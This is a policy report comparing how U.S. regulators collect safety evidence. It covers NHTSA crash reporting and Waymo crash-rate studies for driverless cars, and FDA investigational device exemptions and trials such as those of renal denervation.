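A federal program can collect the same records from every state, including states that ask companies for almost no data. The U.S. Department of Transportation first invited test sites to share their safety data and received none. The department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later ordered companies to report crashes. Researchers have used those reports to compare driverless cars with human drivers, but they had to get mileage data from other sources.

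### The ten proving grounds

In November 2016 the U.S. Department of Transportation invited test tracks, cities, highway corridors and campuses to apply to become official proving grounds for automated vehicles, a designation that brought no federal money. The department's *Solicitation of Proposals for Designation of Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds Pilot* (2016) required each site to appoint a safety officer, who would meet the others every quarter, and to commit to sharing its approach to safety and any test data that were not proprietary or confidential.

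The department received 64 applications. On January 19, 2017, the day before a new president took office, Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx named ten winners, including a Texas partnership, an Army test center, and the city of Pittsburgh together with a Pennsylvania research institute. Foxx expected the group to share its best practices openly so that participants and the public would learn faster (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2017).

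The U.S. Department of Transportation dropped the designations in October 2018. It announced the decision in a policy document, *Preparing for the Future of Transportation*, explaining that testing was growing in many places and that it did not want to "pick winners and losers". According to the department's report to Congress, *Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds*, none of the ten sites had signed the data-sharing agreement or given the department any test data or best practices. The department also could not justify choosing some of these sites over others.

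The department had not directed any support to the sites either, and it had no active program built around them. The report came from officials who had inherited the program from the previous administration and ended it, so they had little reason to dwell on their part in its failure.

The design was weak in any case, because a proving ground gained only a title, and companies could test in Arizona without one. A drone test site, by contrast, needed FAA certificates for many of its flights, and the FAA required flight records as a condition. The report to Congress argued that companies investing tens of billions of dollars in automated driving needed no federal encouragement to test. But investment does not give a company a reason to share what it learns with competitors or the government.

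### Self-assessments and a map

The 2018 policy document also encouraged companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments describing how they design and test their cars. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB found that few companies had submitted one and that NHTSA did not evaluate those it received. Such descriptions are also a poor substitute for data on crashes and miles driven.

In 2020 NHTSA added AV TEST, a website that mapped where companies were testing, using information they chose to provide. Owens (2025) called the map "somewhat outdated" in *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*. Owens is a former acting head of NHTSA and now the chief legal officer of Nuro, which develops driverless vehicles. Such a map could show residents who was testing nearby, but not how safely the cars drove.

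### The Standing General Order

In June 2021 NHTSA issued the Standing General Order under its power to demand information about possible safety defects. It served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, software firms and ride-hailing services, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). By May 2026 the number of companies was 106.

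The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which controls steering and speed while a human driver must watch the road. It applies to prototypes as well as cars on sale. It also applies to public roads nationwide, so a company cannot avoid it by moving its tests from California to Arizona.

A company must report a qualifying crash if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Without this window, a company could leave out a crash like Pony.ai's, in which the automated driving shut off 2.5 seconds before impact. The duty to report begins when the company learns of the crash from any source, such as a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these current deadlines:

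| What happened in the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to a hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| A tow truck removed a vehicle | 5 days | Not required |
| Other crash with more than $1,000 of damage | 15th of the next month | Not required |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | Not required |
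| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | Not required | Not required |

A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise was fined under this order for omitting from its report that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian.

NHTSA has amended its Standing General Order on crash reporting several times. The first version gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. According to Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, the 2023 amendment responded to industry concerns, introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes, and revised the definition of when a system counts as engaged.

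The 2025 amendment made larger cuts to the reporting requirements. It extended the one-day deadline to five days, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), and stopped requiring reports of many minor collisions in which another vehicle hit the automated car. Companies no longer had to file a monthly report when they had nothing to report, and usually only one company had to report each crash. NHTSA estimated that the paperwork would fall from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

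One of the incoming president's transition teams had recommended eliminating the order, according to a Reuters story cited in Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025). Consumer Reports, which tests products and campaigns for buyers, had urged the new secretary to keep the order, but complained that the amended version did little about companies that fail to report crashes.

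### What the public can see

NHTSA publishes the crash reports in spreadsheets that it updates every month. They list the company, the vehicle model, the month, the type of road and what the vehicle hit, usually with a short narrative of the crash. The public can therefore see crash records even from Arizona and Texas, which collect little data of their own. California relies on copies of the same reports.

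Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. Without them, a reader may know that a car hit a cyclist but not how it happened or whether the software should have been able to handle the situation.

The same crash can appear more than once, because companies must update their reports and two companies may hold different information about it. NHTSA adds an identifier to link these reports, but warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that the identifier can be missing or wrong when the vehicle's details are missing or wrong. NHTSA also warns that some companies learn of more crashes than others because their cars transmit more data. A company with good monitoring can therefore look more dangerous than one with poor monitoring.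 This problem is worst for driver assistance, since the maker of a privately owned car may never learn of a crash.

The most serious gap is that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. The California State Assembly's June 2026 paper counts 927 crashes reported by driverless-car companies in the previous 12 months, and NHTSA estimates about 5,425 a year in the coming years. If the count rises that much, the reports alone will not show whether the cars have become more dangerous or just more numerous.

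### NHTSA's replies to its critics

NHTSA invited comments on the order in March 2026 and received fourteen, four of them from one person. Most supported keeping the order but proposed changes. NHTSA rejected the changes for now and explained why in its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

On mileage, the agency replied that the order is an early-warning system for defects and is not meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. It can ask for mileage when it opens an investigation. This is reasonable for finding defects, since a single crash report can reveal a fault. But a regulator needs mileage to tell whether a fault is becoming more common, and outside researchers cannot open investigations to get it. NHTSA also objected to the extra work. That objection is stronger for near misses, which can be hard to define and detect, than for mileage, which companies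 already report to California.

Some commenters wanted independent verification of the reports. NHTSA answered that verification would delay the reports, and that it already compares them with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. Checking a sample of reports after companies file them would avoid the delay. The Cruise case suggests such checks are worthwhile, because the company's first reports left out the worst part of the crash.

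The agency defended excluding minor collisions by citing thousands of earlier reports, which had shown that "fender bender" cases seldom led to useful findings. However, it acknowledged that an automated car can contribute to a crash even when standing still. If a car brakes for no reason and is lightly hit from behind, there may now be no federal record of the collision.

The 2025 cuts saved the industry work, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard they are weak evidence of regulatory capture. NHTSA refused to require more data, but it also kept the reports on driver assistance, which one commenter wanted to abolish. It also turned down the carmakers' association's request for a deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days.

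### Waymo compared with human drivers

To calculate a crash rate, researchers have to get mileage from outside the federal crash reports. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) combined those reports with mileage that companies had submitted to California. It had only about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, far too few to study serious injuries.

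Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2024), used more mileage, comparing crashes over 7.1 million driverless miles with human benchmarks from earlier research. Per mile, Waymo's cars were involved in 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 percent fewer crashes reported to the police, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes several corrections that the benchmark required. The researchers adjusted for vehicle and road type, so that they were not comparing city taxis with trucks on country highways. They also adjusted for unreported human crashes. Waymo has to report even small collisions, so a comparison with police records alone would make human drivers look safer than they are. But any estimate of unreported crashes is uncertain, and one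 that is too high would make Waymo look better than it is.

A second study in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It separately examined crashes with any reported injury, those in which an air bag deployed, and those with a suspected serious injury or a death. It compared them with crash and mileage data for human drivers in the same areas, again adjusting for vehicle and road type, as ScienceBlog reported. Among eleven crash types, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle crashes with injuries also fell significantly.

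Waymo's latest figures, published in September 2026, cover 271 million driverless miles through June. The company calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, an 82 percent reduction, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The figure counts crashes, though some headlines, including Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), reported it as 841 injuries. It implies about 185 actual injury crashes, compared with an expected 1,026. The California State Assembly paper counts 218 injury crashes among all companies' reports to NHTSA since 2021. The totals are compatible, though both depend on what companies reported.

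Waymo has an interest in these results. Its employees carried out both studies, and the company supplied the mileage. Both studies passed peer review, but reviewers do not normally inspect a company's driving logs. The crash counts deserve somewhat more trust than the mileage, because Waymo risks federal penalties if it leaves out a reportable crash, while the order does not cover mileage.

Insurance claims provide a partial check, since they do not depend on what a company tells NHTSA. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent compared with people driving newer cars with modern safety features, so Waymo's advantage does not come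 mainly from having newer cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out this analysis with Waymo, so it was not fully independent either.

### An independent replication

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Getting a crash rate out of the federal reports takes a lot of work, as the study's method shows.

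Human crash records come from the police, but the federal order covers many collisions that nobody would report to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the crash narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. They classed 22 percent of the crashes as "police-reportable" or "maybe." They took human mileage from the Federal Highway Administration and Waymo's mileage from Waymo. They analyzed 736 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

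Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often and were rear-ended 40 percent less often. The second result matters because unnecessary braking could have made them more likely to be hit from behind. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), which is close to the figure in Waymo's own research.

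Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was 4 percent higher in Austin, but Waymo had driven too little there for a firm result (Claims Journal, *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026). Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the smaller gap in San Francisco may reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as police-reportable.

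Chance is unlikely to explain the overall result. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, Waymo had about 64 crashes in roughly 50 million miles. Allowing only for random variation, the true reduction would be between about 60 and 76 percent. Errors in judging the narratives are a greater concern, but Waymo would have had 203 crashes at the human rate, so the researchers would have had to wrongly leave out about 139 to erase the advantage.

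Differences in how and where the cars drive are harder to rule out. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026) lists several, based on a report by Electrek. Waymo's cars did not use freeways in the years studied, and freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including human freeway miles would make human drivers look safer than they are on the streets Waymo uses. Other differences may favor Waymo. Half of its crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 percent of human crashes. Its cars also drove nearly half of their miles without passengers, so there were fewer people in them who could be injured.

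The study provides strong evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers where they operated, but the result does not apply to other companies' cars. Researchers also cannot keep using the same method. Teoh and colleagues described reading the narratives as "unsustainable" as the number of crashes grows, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) called for improvements to the federal monitoring system. The method would become unworkable even sooner if more companies kept their narratives confidential.

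*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crashes in driverless and human-driven cars, which does not require mileage data. For example, a smaller share of crashes at intersections for driverless cars than for human drivers suggests that the driverless cars handle intersections relatively well. The method can use reports from every company, but it cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people, because a dangerous car and a safe one could have the same mix of crashes.

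### AV STEP: permission in exchange for data

In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary program called AV STEP that could have filled part of this gap. A company that joined would have gained a new route to an exemption for vehicles that do not meet federal design standards, such as a taxi without a steering wheel. In return, it would have had to get an independent assessment of its safety practices, including its safety case, and send NHTSA regular reports, including miles driven.

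Companies would have received something valuable in return for their data, an incentive that the proving grounds lacked. But the incentive would have been weaker for a company that converts ordinary cars, because those cars already meet the standards. The data would have covered only the companies that chose to join, so NHTSA would still have needed mileage from the others to compare the whole industry.

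*DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (Mondaq, 2025) reported that in April 2025 the next administration opened an existing exemption program to vehicles built in the United States, in the same package that cut back the Standing General Order. American companies could then seek an exemption without accepting AV STEP's terms, which removed much of the reason to join such a program.

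### Federal law and the states

Congress has tried to set national rules for driverless cars since 2017, when two bills, the SELF DRIVE Act and the AV START Act, would have created a federal framework for judging the cars' safety and preempted some state rules on their design and performance. Both bills failed, and as of April 2026 Congress had not passed a replacement, although House members were working on one, according to Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026). In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways, which showed that states still had considerable power.

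The evidence in 2017 that automated cars were safer than human drivers was much weaker than the Washington Examiner article suggests. The article, an opinion piece by two policy researchers, argues that the failure of the bills led to deaths because the evidence was already clear. Delay does cause harm if the cars are safer. But Google's early test miles were too few to support conclusions about deaths or injuries, and the strongest comparisons used crash reports that companies did not have to file until 2021.

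Owens argues for national rules on different grounds. He warns that development could move abroad as other countries adopt standards, because companies want to know in advance what they must do to sell cars in large numbers. Those companies would be looking for clearer rules, whereas jurisdiction shopping usually means looking for lighter ones. His warning is a prediction, and he is an executive whose company would benefit from the rules he wants. He proposes that companies share data about unusual situations on the road, so that each can learn from the others and drive fewer test miles. The record of the proving grounds suggests that such a program would need to require or reward participation.

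NHTSA plans to turn the Standing General Order, which otherwise expires in April 2028, into a permanent regulation without waiting for Congress. It also wants federal requirements to replace what it calls "an onerous patchwork of State laws and regulations". A single national report would save companies work and make their crashes easier to compare. But if the national report replaced California's reports and still left out mileage, researchers would lose one of the few official sources for calculating crash rates.

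## The investigational device exemption and the trials it produces

An investigational device exemption (IDE) is the permission to run an American trial of an unapproved medical device, such as a new heart valve, on patients. Doctors in the trial must document each patient's use of the device as well as anything that goes wrong, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can inspect the records. The trials therefore record exposure as well as harm, unlike the federal crash reports for driverless cars, which count harms but not miles. The company also has a strong reason to produce data, because it generally cannot sell a high-risk device until the FDA approves it.

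### Where the exemption came from

In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve new drugs for safety and effectiveness, but it did not extend the requirement to devices. In *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments*, Tarver (2026), who directs the FDA's device center, traces the long debate that followed. Concern about injuries linked to the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive placed in the womb, added to the pressure for a law.

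The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sorted devices into three classes by how much regulation they needed. Class I contains simple items such as surgical trays, and Class II ranges from surgical gloves to knee replacements. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could pose an unreasonable risk, such as many heart implants. Class III devices usually need premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review.

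That requirement created the same circular problem that drone regulators later faced, because a company had to show that its device worked in patients before it could lawfully supply the device to them. Section 520(g) of the amended law solved this with an exemption for research. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-295* (1976) says the exemption was meant to encourage useful devices and preserve "optimum freedom for scientific investigators", as far as public health and ethics allowed. The section also required companies to keep records and report the data that the FDA needed to judge safety and effectiveness.

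The FDA published detailed rules for the investigational device exemption (IDE) in January 1980, as part 812 of its regulations. An approved IDE exempts a device from premarket approval, performance standards and most manufacturing rules during the study.

### Which trials need the FDA's permission

The rules classify studies by their risk to participants. eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions*, the government's online edition of the rules, defines a significant-risk device as one that could seriously harm a patient's health, safety or welfare. Typical examples are implants, life-support equipment and devices of substantial importance in diagnosis or treatment. To test one, a company needs approval from both the FDA and an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on human subjects.

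If the risk is not significant, the IRB's approval is enough, and the company sends no application to the FDA. Under the rules, the study counts as already having an IDE. The company must still obtain consent, monitor the study and report unexpected harm.

The company makes the first judgment about risk and explains it to the IRB. If the board disagrees, the company has five working days to tell the FDA. The arrangement depends heavily on the board, which is one reason to worry about companies shopping around for a lenient one.

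Some studies are exempt from most of these rules. The most important exemption covers noninvasive diagnostic devices that put no energy into the body and whose results doctors confirm with an established test. Much diagnostic software can meet those conditions.

### What the application must show

For a significant-risk study, the company must give reasons to believe that the device will work and that the expected benefits and knowledge outweigh the risks to patients. FDA's *IDE Application* requires a report of all earlier laboratory, animal and human tests, including unpublished results that count against the device. The company must also describe how it will manufacture the device consistently.

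The core of the application is the investigational plan, which states the study's purpose, method and risks, the kind and number of patients, and how the company will monitor the work. Unlike the FAA's drone flight log, the plan must make clear, before the first patient takes part, what is being tested. But the FDA lists poorly defined objectives and the omission of adverse information among the common faults in applications.

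If the FDA does not object to an IDE application within 30 days, the application legally counts as approved. The FDA can refuse an IDE if the risks are too high, the consent is inadequate or the study is scientifically unsound, among other reasons.

Congress later limited this power. Under the current U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*, the FDA may not refuse an IDE because the study might fail to support approval of the device, or because a different study might be necessary. This protects small early trials, which nobody expects to be enough for approval. But the FDA may also have to allow a large trial that it expects to be inadequate for approval, so long as the study is sound enough to justify its risks. The company then pays for another trial, but patients will already have taken part in the first.

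The rules also limit how far the device can change during a study. A company may make small improvements and notify the FDA within five working days, but it needs approval before making a significant design change.

### Consent, monitoring and reports of harm

Patients must give informed consent, with narrow exceptions such as certain emergencies. The consent form must explain the purpose of the research, the foreseeable risks and the alternative treatments. It must also state that patients can leave the study at any time and that the FDA may inspect their records.

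The company chooses who monitors the trial, and the monitor can be its own employee. The IRB provides a more independent check, and the FDA can inspect and copy the study's records. FDA officials can see records that identify patients if they suspect that consent was not obtained or that reports are false. If a doctor repeatedly or deliberately submits false information, the FDA can bar that doctor from receiving experimental devices. It then reviews the applications that used the doctor's data to see whether the evidence is sufficient without it.

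The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational Device Exemptions* (2011) sets deadlines for the main reports:

| Event | Required action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected serious harm | Doctor tells the company and the IRB | 10 working days |
| Company learns of that harm | Company evaluates it and tells the FDA, the IRBs and the other doctors | 10 working days |
| Company finds that the harm poses an unreasonable risk | Company stops the affected part of the trial | 5 working days, and no more than 15 after first learning of the harm |
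| Use of the device without consent | Doctor tells the company and the IRB | 5 working days |
| Trial continues | Company sends a progress report to the IRBs and, for significant-risk devices, the FDA | At least yearly |
| Trial ends | Company sends a final report to the same bodies | 6 months |

Harm is "unexpected" if it is serious, associated with the device, and not identified in the investigational plan in kind, severity or frequency. If a plan predicts that 5 percent of patients will have a certain complication, a single case does not trigger the urgent report, though the doctor must still record it. The company's forecast therefore affects how quickly the FDA hears about a problem. This is less open to abuse than California's old disengagement reports, because the FDA reads the forecast before the trial begins.

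### Money and secrecy

A company may charge for an experimental device, but only enough to recover the costs of research, development, manufacture and handling. It may not promote or test-market the device, describe it as safe or effective for the use under study, or unduly prolong the study. These limits are meant to keep companies from using trials to sell unapproved products.

A separate permission, the treatment IDE, covers seriously ill patients outside the trial who have no satisfactory alternative. The company must be actively seeking approval, and the FDA can withdraw the permission if such treatment draws patients away from a controlled study.

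The public sees much less than the FDA does. Under eCFR's *Confidentiality of data and information*, as it stood in August 2026, the FDA will not reveal that an IDE exists until it approves the device, unless the IDE is already public knowledge. Even when it is, the FDA generally keeps the data confidential until approval, although it can release a summary to help the public consider a pending issue. Patients can obtain reports of harm connected with their own use of the device.

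After approving a device, the FDA publishes a detailed summary of the evidence, including any harmful effects. The 1976 law barred other companies from using that summary to prove their own devices safe. This protected a company's investment in its trial but could force a competitor to repeat the work.

A 2007 law made much of this process public by requiring companies to register many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov and post the results. The law does not apply to small feasibility studies. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* (Swanson, Johnston and Ross, 2021) compared trials of high-risk heart devices that finished before and after the law took effect. Registration rose from 50 to 98 percent, the share with posted results from 15 to 84 percent, and publication in journals from 58 to 85 percent.

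In 94 percent of the published accounts, the main outcome matched the one in the FDA's documents. But Swanson and colleagues studied only trials that supported device approvals. A company whose device failed has less to gain from publicity, so these figures probably overstate how much the public learns about device trials in general.

### From the first patients to approval

Developers usually first test a new device in an early feasibility study with a small number of patients, while they can still change the design. They want to learn whether doctors can use the device as intended and whether it causes obvious harm. They then run a larger pivotal trial to show that it is safe and effective for a stated use.

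The company then submits the results in an application for premarket approval. The FDA generally has 180 days to decide, although reviews can take longer. It inspects the factory and usually consults a panel of outside experts about the first device of its kind. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* notes that the agency usually follows the panel's advice but does not have to.

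### Renal denervation and the missing control

Renal denervation, a treatment for high blood pressure, shows how much a decision can depend on a trial's design. A doctor passes a catheter into the arteries that supply the kidneys and destroys surrounding sympathetic nerves, which can raise blood pressure. The early trials concentrated on patients whose blood pressure stayed high despite several drugs.

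The first trial, SYMPLICITY HTN-1, had no control group. After three years, the patients' average systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, had fallen by 32 millimeters of mercury (mmHg). *Effectiveness of renal denervation in the treatment of hypertension* gives several reasons to distrust that figure. Doctors could change the patients' drugs, patients may behave differently when researchers watch them, and people who are nervous at the doctor's office can grow calmer with repeated visits. Patients also tend to enter such a trial when their readings are unusually high, so later readings would often be lower even without treatment.

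SYMPLICITY HTN-2 did have a control group. Researchers randomly assigned 106 patients to denervation or to continued treatment with drugs alone. After six months, systolic pressure had fallen by 32 mmHg in the denervation group and risen by 1 mmHg in the control group, according to *Role of the Sympathetic Nervous System and Its Modulation in Renal Hypertension*.

Chance cannot explain a gap of 33 mmHg. Individual changes had a standard deviation of 23 mmHg in the treated group and 21 in the control group. With about 53 patients in each, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference is roughly

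1.96 × √(23²/53 + 21²/53) ≈ 8 mmHg

The natural tendency of high readings to fall cannot explain it either, because that should have affected both groups. But everyone knew who had received the procedure. Patients encouraged by a promising new treatment may have taken their pills more faithfully, and disappointed patients in the other group less faithfully. Staff who expected a lower reading could have repeated a measurement that looked too high. A larger trial with the same flaw would have made the estimate more precise without removing any such bias.

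*Device-based approaches for renal nerve ablation for hypertension and beyond* criticizes the trial for relying on blood pressure readings taken in the doctor's office and for not monitoring whether patients took their drugs. In the patients who also wore a 24-hour monitor, the average fall after denervation was only 11 mmHg, about a third of the fall measured in the office, which was a warning that the office readings might overstate the effect.

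In SYMPLICITY HTN-3, a US trial run under an IDE, patients did not know which treatment they received. *A Controlled Trial of Renal Denervation for Resistant Hypertension* (Bhatt, Kandzari and colleagues, 2014) reports that the trial randomly assigned two-thirds of patients to renal denervation and one-third to a sham procedure that left the nerves intact. The trial enrolled 535 patients at 88 sites, according to Relias Media.

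| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Fall in office systolic pressure after denervation | Change in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTN-2 | 106 | Drugs alone, unblinded | 32 mmHg | Rise of 1 mmHg |
| HTN-3 | 535 | Sham procedure, patients unaware | 14.1 mmHg | Fall of 11.7 mmHg |

*Renal Denervation after Symplicity HTN-3* reports that the real procedure lowered blood pressure by only 2.39 mmHg more than the sham. The difference was not statistically significant and fell short of the 5 mmHg margin that the researchers had set in advance. Blood pressure fell by 14 mmHg in the treated patients, and by 83 percent as much in the sham group, whose nerves were left alone. Without the sham group for comparison, the 14 mmHg fall would have looked like a success.

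The sham result does not show exactly why pressure fell in those patients, but more reliable pill-taking, calmer visits and the tendency of high readings to fall on their own could all have contributed. The result was not a fluke, though. *The effect of catheter-based sham renal denervation in hypertension* combines nine trials and finds an average fall of 5.5 mmHg in office systolic pressure after a sham procedure.

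HTN-3 did not rule out a worthwhile benefit from denervation. Estimated from the spread of results in HTN-2, the 95 percent range for HTN-3's difference runs from about 2 mmHg worse than the sham to 6.5 mmHg better. *The Role of Renal Denervation in the Treatment of Hypertension in Canada* also discusses the possibility that doctors had not destroyed enough of the nerves, because of the catheter's design or their own inexperience.

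The result still led companies to stop or suspend large research programs, and the American application for the Symplicity device stalled even though the device was authorized for sale in Europe.

### The second attempt

In December 2018 the FDA asked its advisory panel how companies should test devices for high blood pressure. The panel wanted sham controls, 24-hour readings as the main measure, and separate trials of patients on and off drugs, according to slides that the FDA prepared for a later meeting. It considered a device's effect clinically significant if it lowered blood pressure by 5 to 7 mmHg more than a sham. These recommendations addressed most of HTN-2's weaknesses.

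Medtronic, which makes the Symplicity system, ran two sham-controlled trials of a redesigned catheter called Spyral. One involved 366 patients who were off their drugs. The other, which involved 337 patients who stayed on them, missed its main target, according to Medtech Insight's *Medtronic Completes PMA Application For Symplicity Spyral Hypertension Device*.

In August 2023 the panel voted 13 to 0 that Medtronic's Spyral system was safe, but 7 to 6 against its effectiveness. A day earlier it had backed Recor's rival ultrasound device 12 to 0 on safety and 8 to 3 on effectiveness (HCPLive, *FDA Approves Medtronic's Symplicity Spyral Renal Denervation System*). The FDA approved both devices that November (FDA, *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, 2023). It approved Medtronic's system for use alongside other treatment in patients whose blood pressure remained high despite drugs and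 lifestyle changes, and required longer follow-up of patients from both trials.

The FDA's decision to overrule a one-vote majority is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because other sham-controlled evidence supported the treatment. *Randomized Blinded Placebo-Controlled Trials of Renal Sympathetic Denervation for Hypertension* describes pooled results in which denervation lowered both office and 24-hour blood pressure significantly more than a sham did. The benefit was much smaller than the 32 mmHg reduction in the early trials, and reasonable experts could disagree about whether the improvement over the sham was large enough.

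### How strong device evidence usually is

Few device trials are as rigorous as HTN-3. The FDA had recognized this problem by 1993, when a committee led by Robert Temple, a senior drug official, reviewed the agency's device applications. According to *Revolution by Phases* (Kahan, 1996), the committee found studies that lacked a clear hypothesis, a control group or enough patients. In some studies, the people assessing subjective outcomes knew which treatment each patient had received. The FDA became much stricter about trial design after the review.

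The improvement had limits. *Strength of study evidence examined by the FDA in premarket approval* (Dhruva, Bero and Redberg, 2009) covers 78 approvals of high-risk heart devices from 2000 to 2007 and the 123 studies behind them. Only 27 percent of the studies were randomized and 14 percent were blinded. About two-thirds of the approvals depended on a single study.

Just over half of the main outcomes had a control, and nearly a third of those controls came from past records. Of the main outcomes, 88 percent were surrogates, measurements that stand in for what patients care about. Blood pressure is a surrogate because people lower it to prevent strokes and heart attacks.

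Trials from a later period, which partly overlaps the one Dhruva and colleagues studied, were only slightly better. Swanson and colleagues found that 36 percent of the 165 pivotal trials supporting heart devices approved between 2005 and 2020 were randomized and 13 percent were blinded.

The most recent study, *Nonconcurrent Control Use in FDA Approval of High-Risk Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Dhruva and colleagues, 2025), identified 105 high-risk therapeutic devices, across all fields of medicine, that the FDA approved from 2019 to 2023. Thirteen had no pivotal study, and four had no public summary. Of the other 88, only 33 relied entirely on comparisons with patients treated during the same trial. For 52, at least one main analysis used a benchmark from outside the trial. The remaining three were tested in a single group of patients with no such benchmark.

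Devices were usually judged against a performance goal, a number that the device has to reach. For example, a company might have to show that more than 85 percent of patients avoid serious complications. HTN-3's catheter would have met a goal of an average fall of 10 mmHg in blood pressure. Devices met the goal in 62 of the 63 analyses that used one, but the sample contained only approved devices, which makes the high rate less remarkable. A more worrying case is a device that failed its comparison with a control group and then won approval after a comparison with a performance goal.

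These trials are also too small to reveal rare harms. In the 52 approvals that used external benchmarks, a median of 191 patients received the new device. If none of 191 patients suffered a particular injury, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 64, by the rule of three.

Europe's record is no better. *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices* describes a review of 641 studies of 114 devices there. Randomized trials made up 19 percent of the studies for heart devices, 9 percent for orthopedic implants and 29 percent for diabetes systems.

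### The case for flexibility

The FDA defends requiring different evidence for different devices. Tarver argues that a risk-based framework has let the agency adapt to new technology and bring patients small improvements and major advances. The law supports this approach by allowing several kinds of scientific evidence, including studies without matched controls and well-documented case histories. Since 1997, Congress has also told the FDA to use the "least burdensome" route to the evidence it needs.

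There are good medical reasons for some of this. A sham operation exposes patients to risk without hope of benefit, and it can be hard to make convincing. It may also be unnecessary, because FDA guidance accepts comparisons with data from outside the trial for diseases with high and predictable mortality, or with symptoms of predictable duration or severity. If nearly everyone with a torn artery dies without treatment, a sham group isn't needed to show that a device that saves most of them works.

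Blood pressure, by contrast, varies from day to day and responds to attention, expectation and pills. How much flexibility is reasonable therefore depends on how well doctors can predict what would have happened without the device. The FDA's public documents rarely address this. Mooghali and colleagues found a stated reason for using an outside benchmark in only 3 of 79 analyses, and a comparison of the two sets of patients in only 10. The agency may have had sound reasons in the other cases, but outsiders cannot check them.

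Most medical devices do not need a clinical trial to reach the market. *Beyond the 510(k)* reports that of the more than 155,000 devices the FDA has approved or cleared since 1976, about 99 percent came through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most of these applications need no clinical data, according to the Congressional Research Service. A trial would waste time and money for a new model of a familiar thermometer, but the same route can also let a device reach patients because it resembles an older one that nobody tested in a trial either.

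Even a Class III device can change substantially after its pivotal trial. A company can often get approval for a new component, material or software through a supplement to its original application, supported by laboratory tests and little or no new clinical evidence.

The record of harm also becomes less useful once a device is on sale. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but the FDA warns against using its public database of these reports to calculate or compare rates of harm. During the trial, the company could calculate these rates because it knew how many patients had received the device.

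### AI-enabled devices

Most AI software has reached the market without the kind of trial that needs an IDE application. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 products that the FDA listed through 2023. Of these, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through a route for new kinds of moderate-risk device, and 3 through premarket approval. Just over half of the public summaries (368) described a study, and 6 of those studies were randomized trials.

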